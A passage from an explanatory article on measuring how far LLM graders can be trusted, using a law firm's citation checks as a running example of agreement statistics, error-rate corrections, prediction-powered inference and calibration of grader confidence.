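However, a low correlation with an unreliable panel is only weak evidence against a grader. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect grader would correlate with that average at only about 0.48. The best grader's 0.33 is more than two-thirds of that. Correcting for noise therefore changes the interpretation here, although it changed almost nothing in SummEval. The study gives good reason to distrust agreement between graders as a substitute for human labels, but it cannot show how far the graders were from the right answers.

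### Fixed thresholds

The most common thresholds are the verbal labels for kappa that Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Judge's Verdict* lists them as "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. Landis and Koch described the divisions as arbitrary. The labels also take no account of how common faults are, so the grader in the earlier worked example was "substantial" on its validation set and "fair" in use, although its error rates were the same. The confidence interval in Namazov and colleagues' study runs from "slight" to "substantial". Researchers also apply the labels inconsistently. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from law exams, calls a kappa of 0.49 "substantial" rather than "moderate".

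Educational testing has a more demanding standard. In 2012, Williamson, Xi and Breyer published a framework for deciding when software may score essays. Its main conditions are:

- a quadratic-weighted kappa of at least 0.70 between the software and human scores
- a kappa no more than 0.10 below the one between two humans
- average scores within 0.15 standard deviations of each other

The Claude model that scored business decisions much more harshly than the managers did would fail the last condition. Correlation would not detect that harshness. The 0.70 minimum is harder to apply to law. The three experts in *LEXam* had a kappa of only 0.49 with each other, so to meet the minimum, a grader would have to agree with them more than they agreed among themselves.

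Lawyers have faced a similar problem in US litigation, where each side must hand over relevant documents and often uses software to find them. In 2010, Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot compared software with human reviewers, using documents that lawyers had already sorted for the government's review of Verizon's takeover of MCI. Two new teams re-read a sample of 5,000 documents and agreed with the original decisions on 76% and 72% of them. But of the documents that either a new team or the original lawyers had marked as relevant, both had marked only about 16%. Two computer systems matched the original decisions at least as well as the new teams. The original lawyers had marked about a tenth of the sample as relevant, so a program that marked nothing would have agreed with them about 90% of the time, more often than either team.

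Later practice put more weight on what the software had missed. Lawyers review a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate recall, also called sensitivity. In a 2018 order in the *Broiler Chicken* antitrust litigation, a federal court in Illinois required an expert to review a mixed sample without knowing the earlier decisions. The court treated recall of around 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, though not as proof of one.

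The method of sampling discarded documents would work equally well for citations that a grader has passed, but the 70% to 80% figure would be too low. A party that receives most of the relevant documents may have what it needs, whereas a brief that still contains a quarter of its bad citations could lead to sanctions. The acceptable level of agreement or recall depends on the consequences of an error, which no general scale includes.

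### Comparing graders with experts

A more flexible standard requires a grader to agree with experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. In *Judge's Verdict*, three human annotators compared 1,994 AI answers with correct ones, and their average kappa with each other was 0.801. Of 54 graders, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score. Only 27 of those also had a kappa with individual annotators within or above the human range, which confirms that correlation alone is too lenient.

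The human range in *Judge's Verdict* depends on how much kappa varied among three pairs of people. If one person had been erratic, the range would have been wider and more graders would have passed. The standard is also easier to meet when experts agree poorly. In the human rights study, the students' alpha was 0.09, so matching it would not show that a grader is reliable.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison into a formal test. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

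1. Set one expert aside.
2. For each item, measure how closely that expert's label matches the other experts' labels, and how closely the grader's label does.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the grader does at least as well as the expert, and the share on which the expert does at least as well as the grader. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the grader's share is significantly higher than the expert's share minus a margin. Calderon and colleagues use a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
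5. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The grader passes if it beats at least half of them.

The margin reflects the fact that graders are cheaper than people, and it matters a great deal. Suppose a grader and a lawyer tie on 75 of 100 citations, the grader does better on 10 and the lawyer does better on 15. The grader's share is 0.85 and the lawyer's is 0.90. The test statistic is the difference between the shares, minus the margin, divided by its standard error:

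t = (0.05 − 0.20) / 0.05 = −3.0

That is a clear win for the grader (p ≈ 0.002), even though the lawyer did better more often. With a margin of 0.1, t is −1.0 and the grader does not win. The largest margin applies to experts because their time costs the most, but mistakes in expert work also tend to be the most expensive. A law firm should probably choose a margin close to zero.

In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, on nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models, all now old, passed with some form of prompting. When rating images of skin lesions, every model passed on features related to colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A single pass for "dermatology" would have hidden this difference, and a single pass for "contract review" could hide a similar one between clauses.

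### The test applied to law exams

*LEXam* applies the test strictly, with no margin. Fan and colleagues collected questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich and needed a grader for the long written answers. Three experts, all with a Swiss master's degree in law and a completed or ongoing doctorate, independently scored 50 answers from 0 to 10. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 and differed by 1.95 points on average. The grader combined GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 by taking the lowest of their scores for each answer.

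The combined grader was closer than the first expert to the average of the other two experts on 36 of 50 answers. In the same comparison, it was closer than the second expert on 34 answers and the third on 37. All three differences remained significant after correction. This is much stronger evidence than a verbal label for kappa, and it shows that a grader can be a better guide to a panel's opinion than another panel member.

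One reason for caution is that Fan and colleagues compared several models and combinations before choosing this one, so some of its lead may be luck. Another is that exam answers are unusually easy to grade because the professor has already written a model answer, which nobody does for each citation in a brief. The largest gaps between graders and humans were also on answers that the experts themselves disagreed about.

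Calderon and colleagues' test requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical when experts are busy. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the grader's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. By default, the grader passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. If the humans' alpha is 0.70, their disagreement is 0.30, and a 10% increase would lower alpha to 0.67.

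Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. With the best prompt for each, graders passed in 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. On one dataset the humans' alpha was 0.90 and no grader passed. The test also worked well on a set of labelled photographs, a rare case where the right answers were known. It passed eight of the nine pairs of grader and prompt that were at least as accurate as the human annotators, and none of the 36 less accurate pairs.

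The permitted loss grows as human agreement falls, so a grader that answers at random could pass when agreement is very low. If human alpha is 0.05, for example, alpha may fall to −0.045. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, random graders began to pass when human alpha was below 0.1, so the researchers recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. The students' thoroughness scores in the human rights study would not qualify. Many sets of citations with few faults would also not qualify, because rare faults lower alpha too. A developer would need to add more faulty citations to those sets.

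### The advantage of being compared with an average

LLM graders sometimes appear to agree with experts better than the experts agree with each other. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had two clinically trained annotators rate 60 AI responses to people in distress. The annotators judged whether each response soothed the person, reframed the situation, or endorsed the person's own view of who was to blame. Two LLM graders and a group of people without clinical training also rated the responses.

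| Pair (weighted kappa) | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert and the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Experts' average and Qwen | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Experts' average and Claude | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Experts' average and lay raters' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Chi and colleagues warn that their figures do not mean the graders outperformed the experts, even though both graders seem to do far better than a second expert on endorsement. Each expert was compared with one other expert, while the graders were compared with an average, in which some individual quirks had cancelled out.

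The lay raters show how misleading the comparison can be. Their average matched the experts' average as well as one expert matched the other, even though they barely agreed with each other about endorsement (reliability 0.08) and their majority vote missed 40% of the instances that both experts had identified.

The earlier formulas give a rough estimate of how much averaging contributes to the graders' higher agreement. If weighted kappa behaves like a correlation, one expert's reliability is 0.40 and the reliability of two experts' average is 0.57. A third, equally reliable expert would then have an agreement of √(0.40 × 0.57) = 0.48 with that average, so averaging explains about a third of the gap between 0.40 and the graders' results. The rest could be a real advantage for the graders or chance, since the confidence interval for the experts' agreement runs from 0.04 to 0.64. If the true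 value were 0.64, a third expert would reach about 0.71, higher than either grader.

One reply to the objection is to measure graders and experts against the same kind of reference. *Judge's Verdict* compares each grader with one person at a time. Calderon and colleagues set one expert aside, then compare both that expert and the grader with the remaining experts, so neither has an easier target. This makes the *LEXam* result more convincing than comparing the first two rows of the table would be.

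Even a fair comparison favors a grader whose judgments are typical of the panel. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible grader in their test always predicts the panel's majority verdict or average score. That is desirable if experts differ mostly because of slips, but less so if one lawyer on a panel of three has noticed something the other two missed, because the test then counts against a grader that noticed it too.

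### Questions with more than one acceptable answer

Lawyers may also disagree because more than one answer is reasonable, as with the *Mullane* citation to page 318. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual method of validating graders fails in such cases because it forces each person to choose one answer, even when they consider more than one acceptable, and then treats that choice as the only right one.

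This can lead a developer to choose the worse grader. Suppose a validation set has 60 clearly sound citations, 20 clearly faulty ones and 20 that a reasonable lawyer could pass or flag. The lawyers labeling the set are used to being lenient, so they pass 18 of the last 20.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly sound citations passed | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Clearly faulty citations flagged | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
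| Debatable citations matching the lawyers' choice | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Agreement rate | 82% | 88% |

Grader A flags every debatable citation but never gives an unreasonable verdict. Grader B misses half of the clear faults, yet it agrees with the lawyers more often because, like them, it tends to pass debatable citations.

Guerdan and colleagues found a similar effect with real models. They had five commercial models rate whether online comments were toxic. The grader selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several acceptable answers. Toxicity is more subjective than most citation checks, so the effect in law may well be smaller. It is likely to be larger for clause review than for citation checks, because words like "reasonable" and "material" leave room for judgment.

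Their solution is to ask people to select every answer they consider reasonable. Researchers cannot recover this information from forced choices afterwards. If 90% of lawyers pass a citation, 90% may think it is clearly sound, or all of them may think it is debatable and most prefer to pass debatable citations. Adding a "maybe" option also works if the instructions tell people to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

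Another response is to make the rubric more precise, as Namazov and colleagues' four experts did over twelve decisions. A rule that the cited page must itself state the full proposition would settle many arguments about page 318. Such a rule makes labels more reliable, but it can make them less valid if it is stricter than what courts or clients care about. A law firm has to pass or flag each citation, so it could reasonably decide to flag all debatable ones. The reference labels should then follow that policy instead of the labellers' habits.

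Omar and colleagues give a different argument for single labels. They argue that people need one answer per item for most purposes, so the experts' shared judgment is what matters. Their own simulations show a drawback when a panel contains two groups with different views. A grader that follows the larger group usually passes, while one that follows the smaller group rarely does when the larger group dominates the panel. They suggest testing the grader separately against each group if both views matter. A firm whose litigators and transactional lawyers read the same clause differently would then need at least three labels per item from each group.

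## From agreement to error rates and a reported confidence

In the balanced validation set, the grader's 90% agreement rate equals the chance that one of its flags is right. In the batch of 1,000 citations, that chance is 16%. The agreement rate matches the chance that a flag is right only when half the items are faulty, which is common in validation sets but rare in a law firm's files.

### Predictive values and Bayes' rule

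Bayes' rule gives the predictive values for any base rate. If b is the base rate:

chance that a flag is right = sensitivity × b / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

chance that a pass is right = specificity × (1 − b) / (specificity × (1 − b) + (1 − sensitivity) × b)

In the first formula, the top is the share of all items that are faulty and flagged. The bottom is the share of all items that are flagged, including the false alarms. The second formula does the same for passes. With sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, the results are:

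| Base rate | Flags that are right | Passes that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% | 97.3% |
| 10% | 50% | 98.8% |
| 5% | 32% | 99.4% |
| 2% | 16% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 8% | 99.9% |

The agreement rate is 90% in every row.

The same rule is easier to use with odds. A flag multiplies the odds of a fault by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 9 for this grader. At a 2% base rate the odds start at 1 to 49, so a flag raises them to 9 to 49, a 16% probability. A pass divides the odds by 9, which leaves 1 fault in 442 passed citations. A lawyer who expects more faults, perhaps because a chatbot wrote the draft, can start from higher odds and use the same multiplier.

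Whether improving a grader makes its flags or its passes more reliable depends mainly on which error rate falls. At a 2% base rate, raising sensitivity from 90% to 99% leaves only 1 fault in about 4,400 passes, but the share of flags that are correct barely changes, reaching 17%. Raising specificity to 99% instead makes 65% of flags correct and hardly affects the passes. A developer therefore needs both error rates, since of two graders with the same overall score, one can miss more faults while the other raises more false flags.

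### Correcting the flag rate

For a whole batch, the figure to correct is the flag rate, which combines faults caught with false alarms:

flag rate = sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)

Collecting the terms that contain b gives:

flag rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × b

Solving for b then gives the true fault rate:

b = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

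Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The denominator is Youden's J. For the batch, the flag rate of 11.6% gives an estimated fault rate of (0.116 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 0.02, or 2%, which matches the true rate.

The correction works perfectly here because the example uses the grader's exact error rates. A real developer has only estimates from a validation set, where chance could easily change the number of sound citations the grader passes by three in either direction. If the grader had passed 93 of the 100 sound citations in that set instead of 90, the corrected fault rate would have been 5.5%. If it had passed 87, the result would have been −1.8%, which is impossible.

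### The margin of error

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan-Gladen estimate with a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the batch and the validation set. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose ranges contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. With n items in the batch, m₁ faulty items in the validation set and m₀ sound ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately:

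[flag rate × (1 − flag rate) / n + (1 − b)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + b² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / J²

For the 1,000 citations and 100 labelled items per class, this gives a standard error of 3.9 percentage points and a 95% margin of error of 7.6 points. The estimate is 2%, so the data are compatible with anything from no faults to nearly 10%. Lee and colleagues' full method also adds one success and one failure to the counts behind each estimated error rate, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. The full method gives an interval of 0% to 8.5%.

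Almost nine-tenths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity, so running the grader on a million citations instead of a thousand would reduce the margin only from 7.6 points to 7.2. The usual interval around the raw flag rate, 9.6% to 13.6%, looks precise but does not contain the true rate of 2%.

Lee and colleagues tested their corrected interval in simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 labelled ones. The simulated grader marked 90% of correct answers as correct and 70% of incorrect answers as incorrect, and the share of correct answers varied from 0% to 100%. Over 10,000 repetitions at each level, the corrected interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time. The interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few levels where the two kinds of error cancelled out. In a test using human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, the corrected intervals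 for six models contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

These results depend on correct reference labels and on the grader having the same sensitivity and specificity in the batch as in the validation set. The method's main advantage is that the base rate can differ between the two, so a developer can fill a validation set with faults and still use it to correct results from a batch that has few.

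The developer can also narrow the interval by dividing the labels unevenly. Lee and colleagues start with about ten labelled items of each kind, estimate the two error rates, and then label more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty. In the running example, their formula would assign about 177 of 200 labels to sound citations and 23 to faulty ones. That reduces the margin to about 6 points but makes the estimate of sensitivity much less precise. A firm that cares most about missed faults would not want to split the labels this way.

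A weak grader makes the margin much wider, because the formula divides by J². If sensitivity and specificity were both 70%, the margin in the example would be 23 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a J of only 0.09, with a confidence interval that included zero, when Mistral Large graded a smaller model's answers to biology questions. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11.

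Correcting the raw flag rate can make the estimate worse, even with a good grader. If 40% of the citations in the batch were faulty, the raw flag rate would be 42% on average, only two points too high. The corrected estimate would not have this bias, but its standard error would be 3.3 points, so it would typically be further from the truth. Fiedler recommends reporting J with an interval before relying on a correction. He also warns against reusing error rates across models without checking them, because doing so reversed the result of a comparison in one of his tests.

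### When experts do better without the grader

Correcting a grader takes expert time that could go into reading the batch directly. If lawyers read 200 citations picked at random from the batch, the margin would be about 1.9 points, compared with 7.6 points if they used the same 200 labels to measure the grader's errors.

Lee and colleagues derive a formula for when the grader is worth using for this purpose. Under it, a grader with 90% sensitivity and specificity beats the same number of expert labels only if between 17% and 83% of the items are faulty, even when the grader can check unlimited items. At a 2% base rate, both error rates would have to be below about 2%. None of the seven models they tested on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough at any base rate, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

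This limits a grader's usefulness for estimating how many faults a batch contains, but not for finding them. Reading 200 citations gives a good estimate of the total but finds only about four of the 20 faults, while the grader flags 18.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another correction in 2023, prediction-powered inference (PPI). Experts label a random sample of the batch. The developer measures how far the grader's flag rate in that sample differs from the true fault rate, then subtracts that difference from the flag rate in the rest of the batch. This method doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity.

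Suppose lawyers read 200 random citations from the batch and find four faults, while the grader flags 23 of the same 200. The grader's flag rate in the sample is therefore 9.5 percentage points too high. It flags 11.6% of the remaining 800, so the estimated fault rate for the batch is 11.6% − 9.5% = 2.1%.

A later version, PPI++, reduces the weight on the grader's verdicts when they are less informative. It starts with the fault rate in the experts' sample and adjusts it:

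estimate = experts' fault rate + λ × (flag rate in the rest of the batch − flag rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the grader. The best value here is about 0.12.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derived variance formulas for these methods and proved that, in large samples, PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect grader. Their formulas give the following approximate margins for the running example, with 200 random expert labels and a batch of 1,000:

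| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 1.8 |
| Expert labels alone | 1.9 |
| Original PPI | 4.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 5.9 |

These margins are rough because there are so few faults. An exact interval for four faults in 200 is about 0.5% to 5%. The order of the margins is still informative, with the original PPI less precise than ignoring the grader and PPI++ only slightly more precise than ignoring it.

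Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using a random 10% of the votes (41 to 49 votes) as labels. Their 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 35 to 44 with PPI. With Rogan-Gladen they were 76 to 96 points wide, which is too wide to be useful on a 100-point scale. For several combinations of grader and model, the interval around the raw score never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits.

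Lee and colleagues nonetheless prefer Rogan-Gladen because PPI fails when the labelled items have a different base rate from the batch. In the balanced validation set, half of the citations are faulty and the grader flags half of the whole set, so PPI makes no correction and leaves the batch's flag rate at 11.6%. Rogan-Gladen, using the same set, corrects it to 2%. Both groups are right about their own case, so a developer who can get random expert labels from the batch itself should use PPI++, and one who has only a constructed validation set should use Rogan-Gladen and accept the wide margin.

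### How many labels a grader is worth

The benefit of PPI++ can be expressed as an effective sample size, which *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* defines as the number of expert labels that would give an equally narrow interval without a grader. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library for applying these methods. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for planning:

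effective sample size = m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m / N))

Here m is the number of expert labels, N is the total number of items, and ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts'. At a 2% base rate of faulty citations, the grader in the running example has a ρ² of 0.12, so 200 expert labels in a batch of 1,000 have an effective sample size of 222. If half the citations were faulty, ρ² would be 0.64 and the effective sample size would be 410. With the same agreement rate, the grader adds the equivalent of 22 expert labels in the first batch and 210 in the second.

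Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and considers a grader with a ρ² below 0.2 too poor to justify using. At a 2% base rate, the working grader has a kappa of 0.24 and its ρ² falls below 0.2. The low kappa correctly indicates that the grader adds little to an estimate of the fault rate, though it might seem to be an artefact of rare faults.

Arawjo also shows why the correction is needed even when agreement is high. Researchers often use graders to compare groups, for example to see whether one drafting tool makes more errors than another. In Arawjo's simulations, biased graders with a kappa of 0.81 on pass-or-fail verdicts still led to a false finding of a difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. For graded scores, the risk was highest when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that random errors hide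 a grader's bias, so the same bias looks more like a real effect when the grader is more consistent.

One of Arawjo's examples uses 860 real student essays on four topics. Six models scored them, and their average score had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human raters on a sample of 30 essays per topic. A standard test on the models' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and slightly underrated those on another, which an overall kappa cannot show. After a PPI correction, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

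### Testing a claim against a limit

Sometimes a client only wants assurance that the fault rate is below a fixed limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this in *Noisy but Valid*. It converts the limit on the fault rate into a limit on the flag rate, then lowers the flag-rate limit to allow for uncertainty about the grader.

If the client's limit is 5%, a batch exactly at the limit would have a flag rate of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14%. The running batch has a flag rate of 11.6%. If the firm knew the grader's error rates exactly, allowing for chance in the batch would lower the cut-off to 12.2%, and the batch would pass. But the firm has estimated those rates from 100 items of each kind, and allowing for that uncertainty as well lowers the cut-off to 9.0%, so the batch fails even though its true fault rate is 2%.

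Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate the error rates the "oracle gap". They found it in every practical method they tested, including versions of PPI. Those versions had more power than their own test, but they accept the lower power because their method shows which of the grader's error rates is causing the trouble. In this example, a firm that wants the assurance would do better to have lawyers read 200 random citations. If the lawyers found four or fewer faults, the firm could rule out a fault rate of 5% or more at the usual 5% significance level.

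### Sample sizes and zero observed misses

The number of expert labels needed depends on the claim. If a grader catches 90 of 100 faults, a 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 83% to 94%. Narrowing the margin to five points either way takes about 140 faulty items, and estimating specificity that precisely takes a similar number of sound ones. When faults are rare, small uncertainties in specificity make a large difference to the share of flags that are correct. At a 2% base rate and 90% sensitivity, about 10% of flags would be correct if specificity were 83%, and about 23% if it were 94%.

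A grader that misses none of k faults may still have a miss rate above zero, though developers are often tempted to make their strongest claims from such a result. If the true miss rate is r, the chance of missing none of the k faults is (1 − r)ᵏ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives the highest plausible miss rate, which is roughly 3 / k for larger samples.

| Faults tested, none missed | Upper 95% limit on the miss rate |
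|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

A random sample of 200 citations at a 2% base rate contains about four faults. A grader that catches all four might still miss half of all faults. Experts would have to read almost 3,000 randomly chosen citations to find 59 faults, so developers usually construct faulty items instead, though the result then applies only to the kinds of faults they constructed.

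PPI has the same problem, because it counts perfect agreement in the labelled sample as proof of a perfect grader. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items to the labelled set, one false alarm and one missed fault, and disclosing them. He also sets a minimum of 15 expert labels per group and recommends at least 30. That may be enough for essay scores but is far too few for rare faults, because at a 2% base rate, 30 random citations are more likely than not to contain no faults.

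Small samples also make the intervals themselves less reliable. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* suggests the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, when samples are too small for the usual formulas. But in one test with 20 items from Arawjo's simulations of small evaluations, a common kind of bootstrap interval contained the true difference 88% of the time instead of 95%, and a more elaborate kind only 82%. The developer must also fix the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps adding labels until the interval looks good can no longer claim 95% confidence.

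A law firm can often get more from its experts' time by having them read a larger share of the flagged citations than of the passed ones. Its lawyers have to read the 116 flagged citations anyway, and would find the 18 real faults. Suppose they also read a random 300 of the 884 passed citations and find no faults. If eight or more of the 884 were faulty, the chance of finding none would be below 5%, so the firm can say with 95% confidence that at most seven are. The whole batch then contains between 18 and 25 faults. This takes 416 labels, but because most of the faults are among the flagged citations, it gives a much narrower range than any of the earlier methods did with 200. It also requires no estimate of sensitivity or specificity.

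### A reported 88 out of 90

In October 2026, AI Seer, a Singapore company that sells automated fact-checking, announced that its system had correctly classified 88 of 90 legal citations as supporting or not supporting the claims attached to them. The company built the test from real US federal court opinions. It reported a cost of $0.10 per 100 checks. It ran nine leading models on the same items and said that those at least as accurate as its system cost 17 to 115 times as much.

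The headline figure is 98%, with a 95% interval from about 92% to 99%. The true error rate could therefore be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 8%, even for citations like those in the test. Small differences between systems on 90 items are also weak evidence that one is more accurate. Suppose a rival got 85 right, and AI Seer's system was correct on all three items where their results differed. If the two were equally accurate, all three would favor the same system a quarter of the time by chance.

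The total of 88 is also not enough to calculate a predictive value. Suppose 45 of the 90 citations were faulty. If both errors were false alarms, specificity would be 96%, and only about 31% of flags would be right at a 2% base rate. If both were missed faults, every flag in the test would be right. But zero false alarms in 45 sound citations is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 6%, which would make fewer than a quarter of flags right at the same base rate. Accuracy of 98% is a good result, but a lawyer should not read it as the chance that a flag is correct.

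### What a confidence statement should contain

Arawjo's checklist for researchers covers the grader, the human raters, the sampling and the correction. A firm or vendor making a claim about automated checks needs most of the same items, and a few more because faults are rare:

- **The check:** what counts as a fault, which documents the claim covers, and how results such as "missing information" entered the figures.
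- **The grader:** the exact model version, prompt and settings, with confirmation that nobody adjusted them using the validation items.
- **The reference labels:** who made them, how the labellers settled disagreements, and how often they agreed before discussing them.
- **The sample:** whether the items came at random from real work or contained constructed faults, and whether the developer fixed the number in advance.
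- **The four counts:** faults flagged, faults missed, sound items flagged and sound items passed.
- **The error rates:** sensitivity and specificity, each with an interval, including when the observed number of errors is zero.
- **The base rate:** the figure used for new items, and where it came from.
- **The result:** the predictive value of a flag or a pass, or the corrected fault rate, with its interval and the method behind it.

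The firm's lawyers read all 116 flagged citations and a random 300 of the 884 that the grader passed. They found 18 faults among the flagged citations and none in the sample of passes. Once they have corrected those 18, they can say with 95% confidence that at most seven of the 1,000 citations are still faulty.

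## Confidence in individual verdicts

In the running example, two of the 884 citations that the grader passed are faulty, but you can't tell which two from the agreement rate and error rates. On those figures, every pass has the same 99.8% chance of being right. A lawyer with time to read 50 of the passed citations needs a signal that differs between citations to choose which ones to read.

### Sources of confidence

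The easiest signal to get is a probability that the grader states itself, such as "95% sure". It is useful only if the grader states lower numbers for the cases it gets wrong. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had GPT-4-turbo predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and the model was right 72% of the time. When they paired right verdicts with wrong ones, the right verdict had the higher stated confidence in only 55% of pairs (counting ties as half), where chance would give 50%. On the same measure, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, got 48% to 50% from a small Qwen model on three datasets, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

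A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so a developer with access to those probabilities can also estimate its confidence by comparing the probabilities of "pass" and "flag". This method did somewhat better in Jung and colleagues' test, at 64%, but it was just as overconfident as the stated numbers.

Developers can also run the grader several times and see how often the verdict changes. This works only if the grader's errors are unstable, because a grader that makes the same mistake every time looks consistent. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found an example in AI-written advice in regulated fields such as finance. GPT-4o-mini gave each response the same safety verdict in all six languages tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the same responses unsafe, on the grounds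 that a language model should not give such advice. GPT-4o-mini's consistency therefore doesn't show that its standard was right.

Jung and colleagues got better results by running the grader five times, each time with a few examples of a different person's choices in the prompt, and averaging the probabilities. The right verdict then had higher confidence than the wrong one in 72% of pairs. The figure was still 71% when they assigned the example choices at random, so most of the gain seems to come from varying the prompt rather than from imitating real people.

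A grader's internal states may also contain useful information that its verdict leaves out. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, recorded the internal states of two models as they scored the SummEval summaries, and trained simple classifiers to predict the experts' ratings from those states. In seven of eight comparisons, the classifiers agreed with the experts better than the models' own scores did. For coherence, using a classifier raised Gemma 3's alpha from 0.50 to 0.68. Some of this gain may be spurious, because the same 16 summarization systems appeared in the training and test data, so a classifier could have learned to recognise the better systems. The method also requires many expert labels (1,280 summaries here) and access to the model's internals, which most commercial providers do not offer.

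### Measuring and repairing calibration

Suppose a grader gives 200 verdicts on a validation set, half with 99% confidence and half with 90%.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Confidence after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 91 | 91% |
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 75% |

The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of verdicts in each group. Here it is (0.5 × 0.08) + (0.5 × 0.15) = 0.115. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. It is 0.149 here, and lower is better. Overconfidence like this is common, and *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) documents it in a test of 14 models with these and other measures.

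Developers can repair the probabilities with expert labels. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every stated probability by one number, T, chosen to fit the labels as well as possible:

new log-odds = old log-odds / T

In the example the best T is about 2, which amounts to taking the square root of the odds. Odds of 99 to 1 become about 10 to 1, or 91%, and odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, or 75%. Platt scaling fits two numbers:

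new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The extra number b shifts all the probabilities in one direction. If each probability is the chance that a citation is faulty, b can correct a grader that is consistently too lenient, which temperature scaling cannot do.

Temperature scaling reduces the calibration error to almost zero, but it only lowers the Brier score to 0.135. It keeps the verdicts in the same order of confidence, so it cannot make the grader better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. A grader that assigned 83% confidence to every verdict would also have a calibration error of zero, since 166 of the 200 verdicts are right, but its confidence scores would not help a lawyer decide what to read first. The Brier score does distinguish the two graders, since this one would score 0.141.

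The corrected probabilities also hold only at a similar base rate, because the chance that a flag is right depends on the base rate. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines other ways corrections can fail on a new domain.

### Accepting some verdicts and referring the rest

Selective checking means accepting verdicts above a confidence threshold and referring the rest to an expert. A grader's confidence need not be well calibrated for this, as long as it ranks the cases well. Jung and colleagues choose the threshold as follows:

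1. Collect human labels for a few hundred items from the same source as the new cases. Their main tests used 500.
2. Run the grader on these items and record its verdict and confidence.
3. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999. Count how often the verdicts above it differ from the human labels, and calculate an upper confidence limit for the true rate of disagreement.
4. Lower the threshold in steps for as long as that limit stays below the maximum the user allows.
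5. Accept new verdicts above the last threshold that passed.

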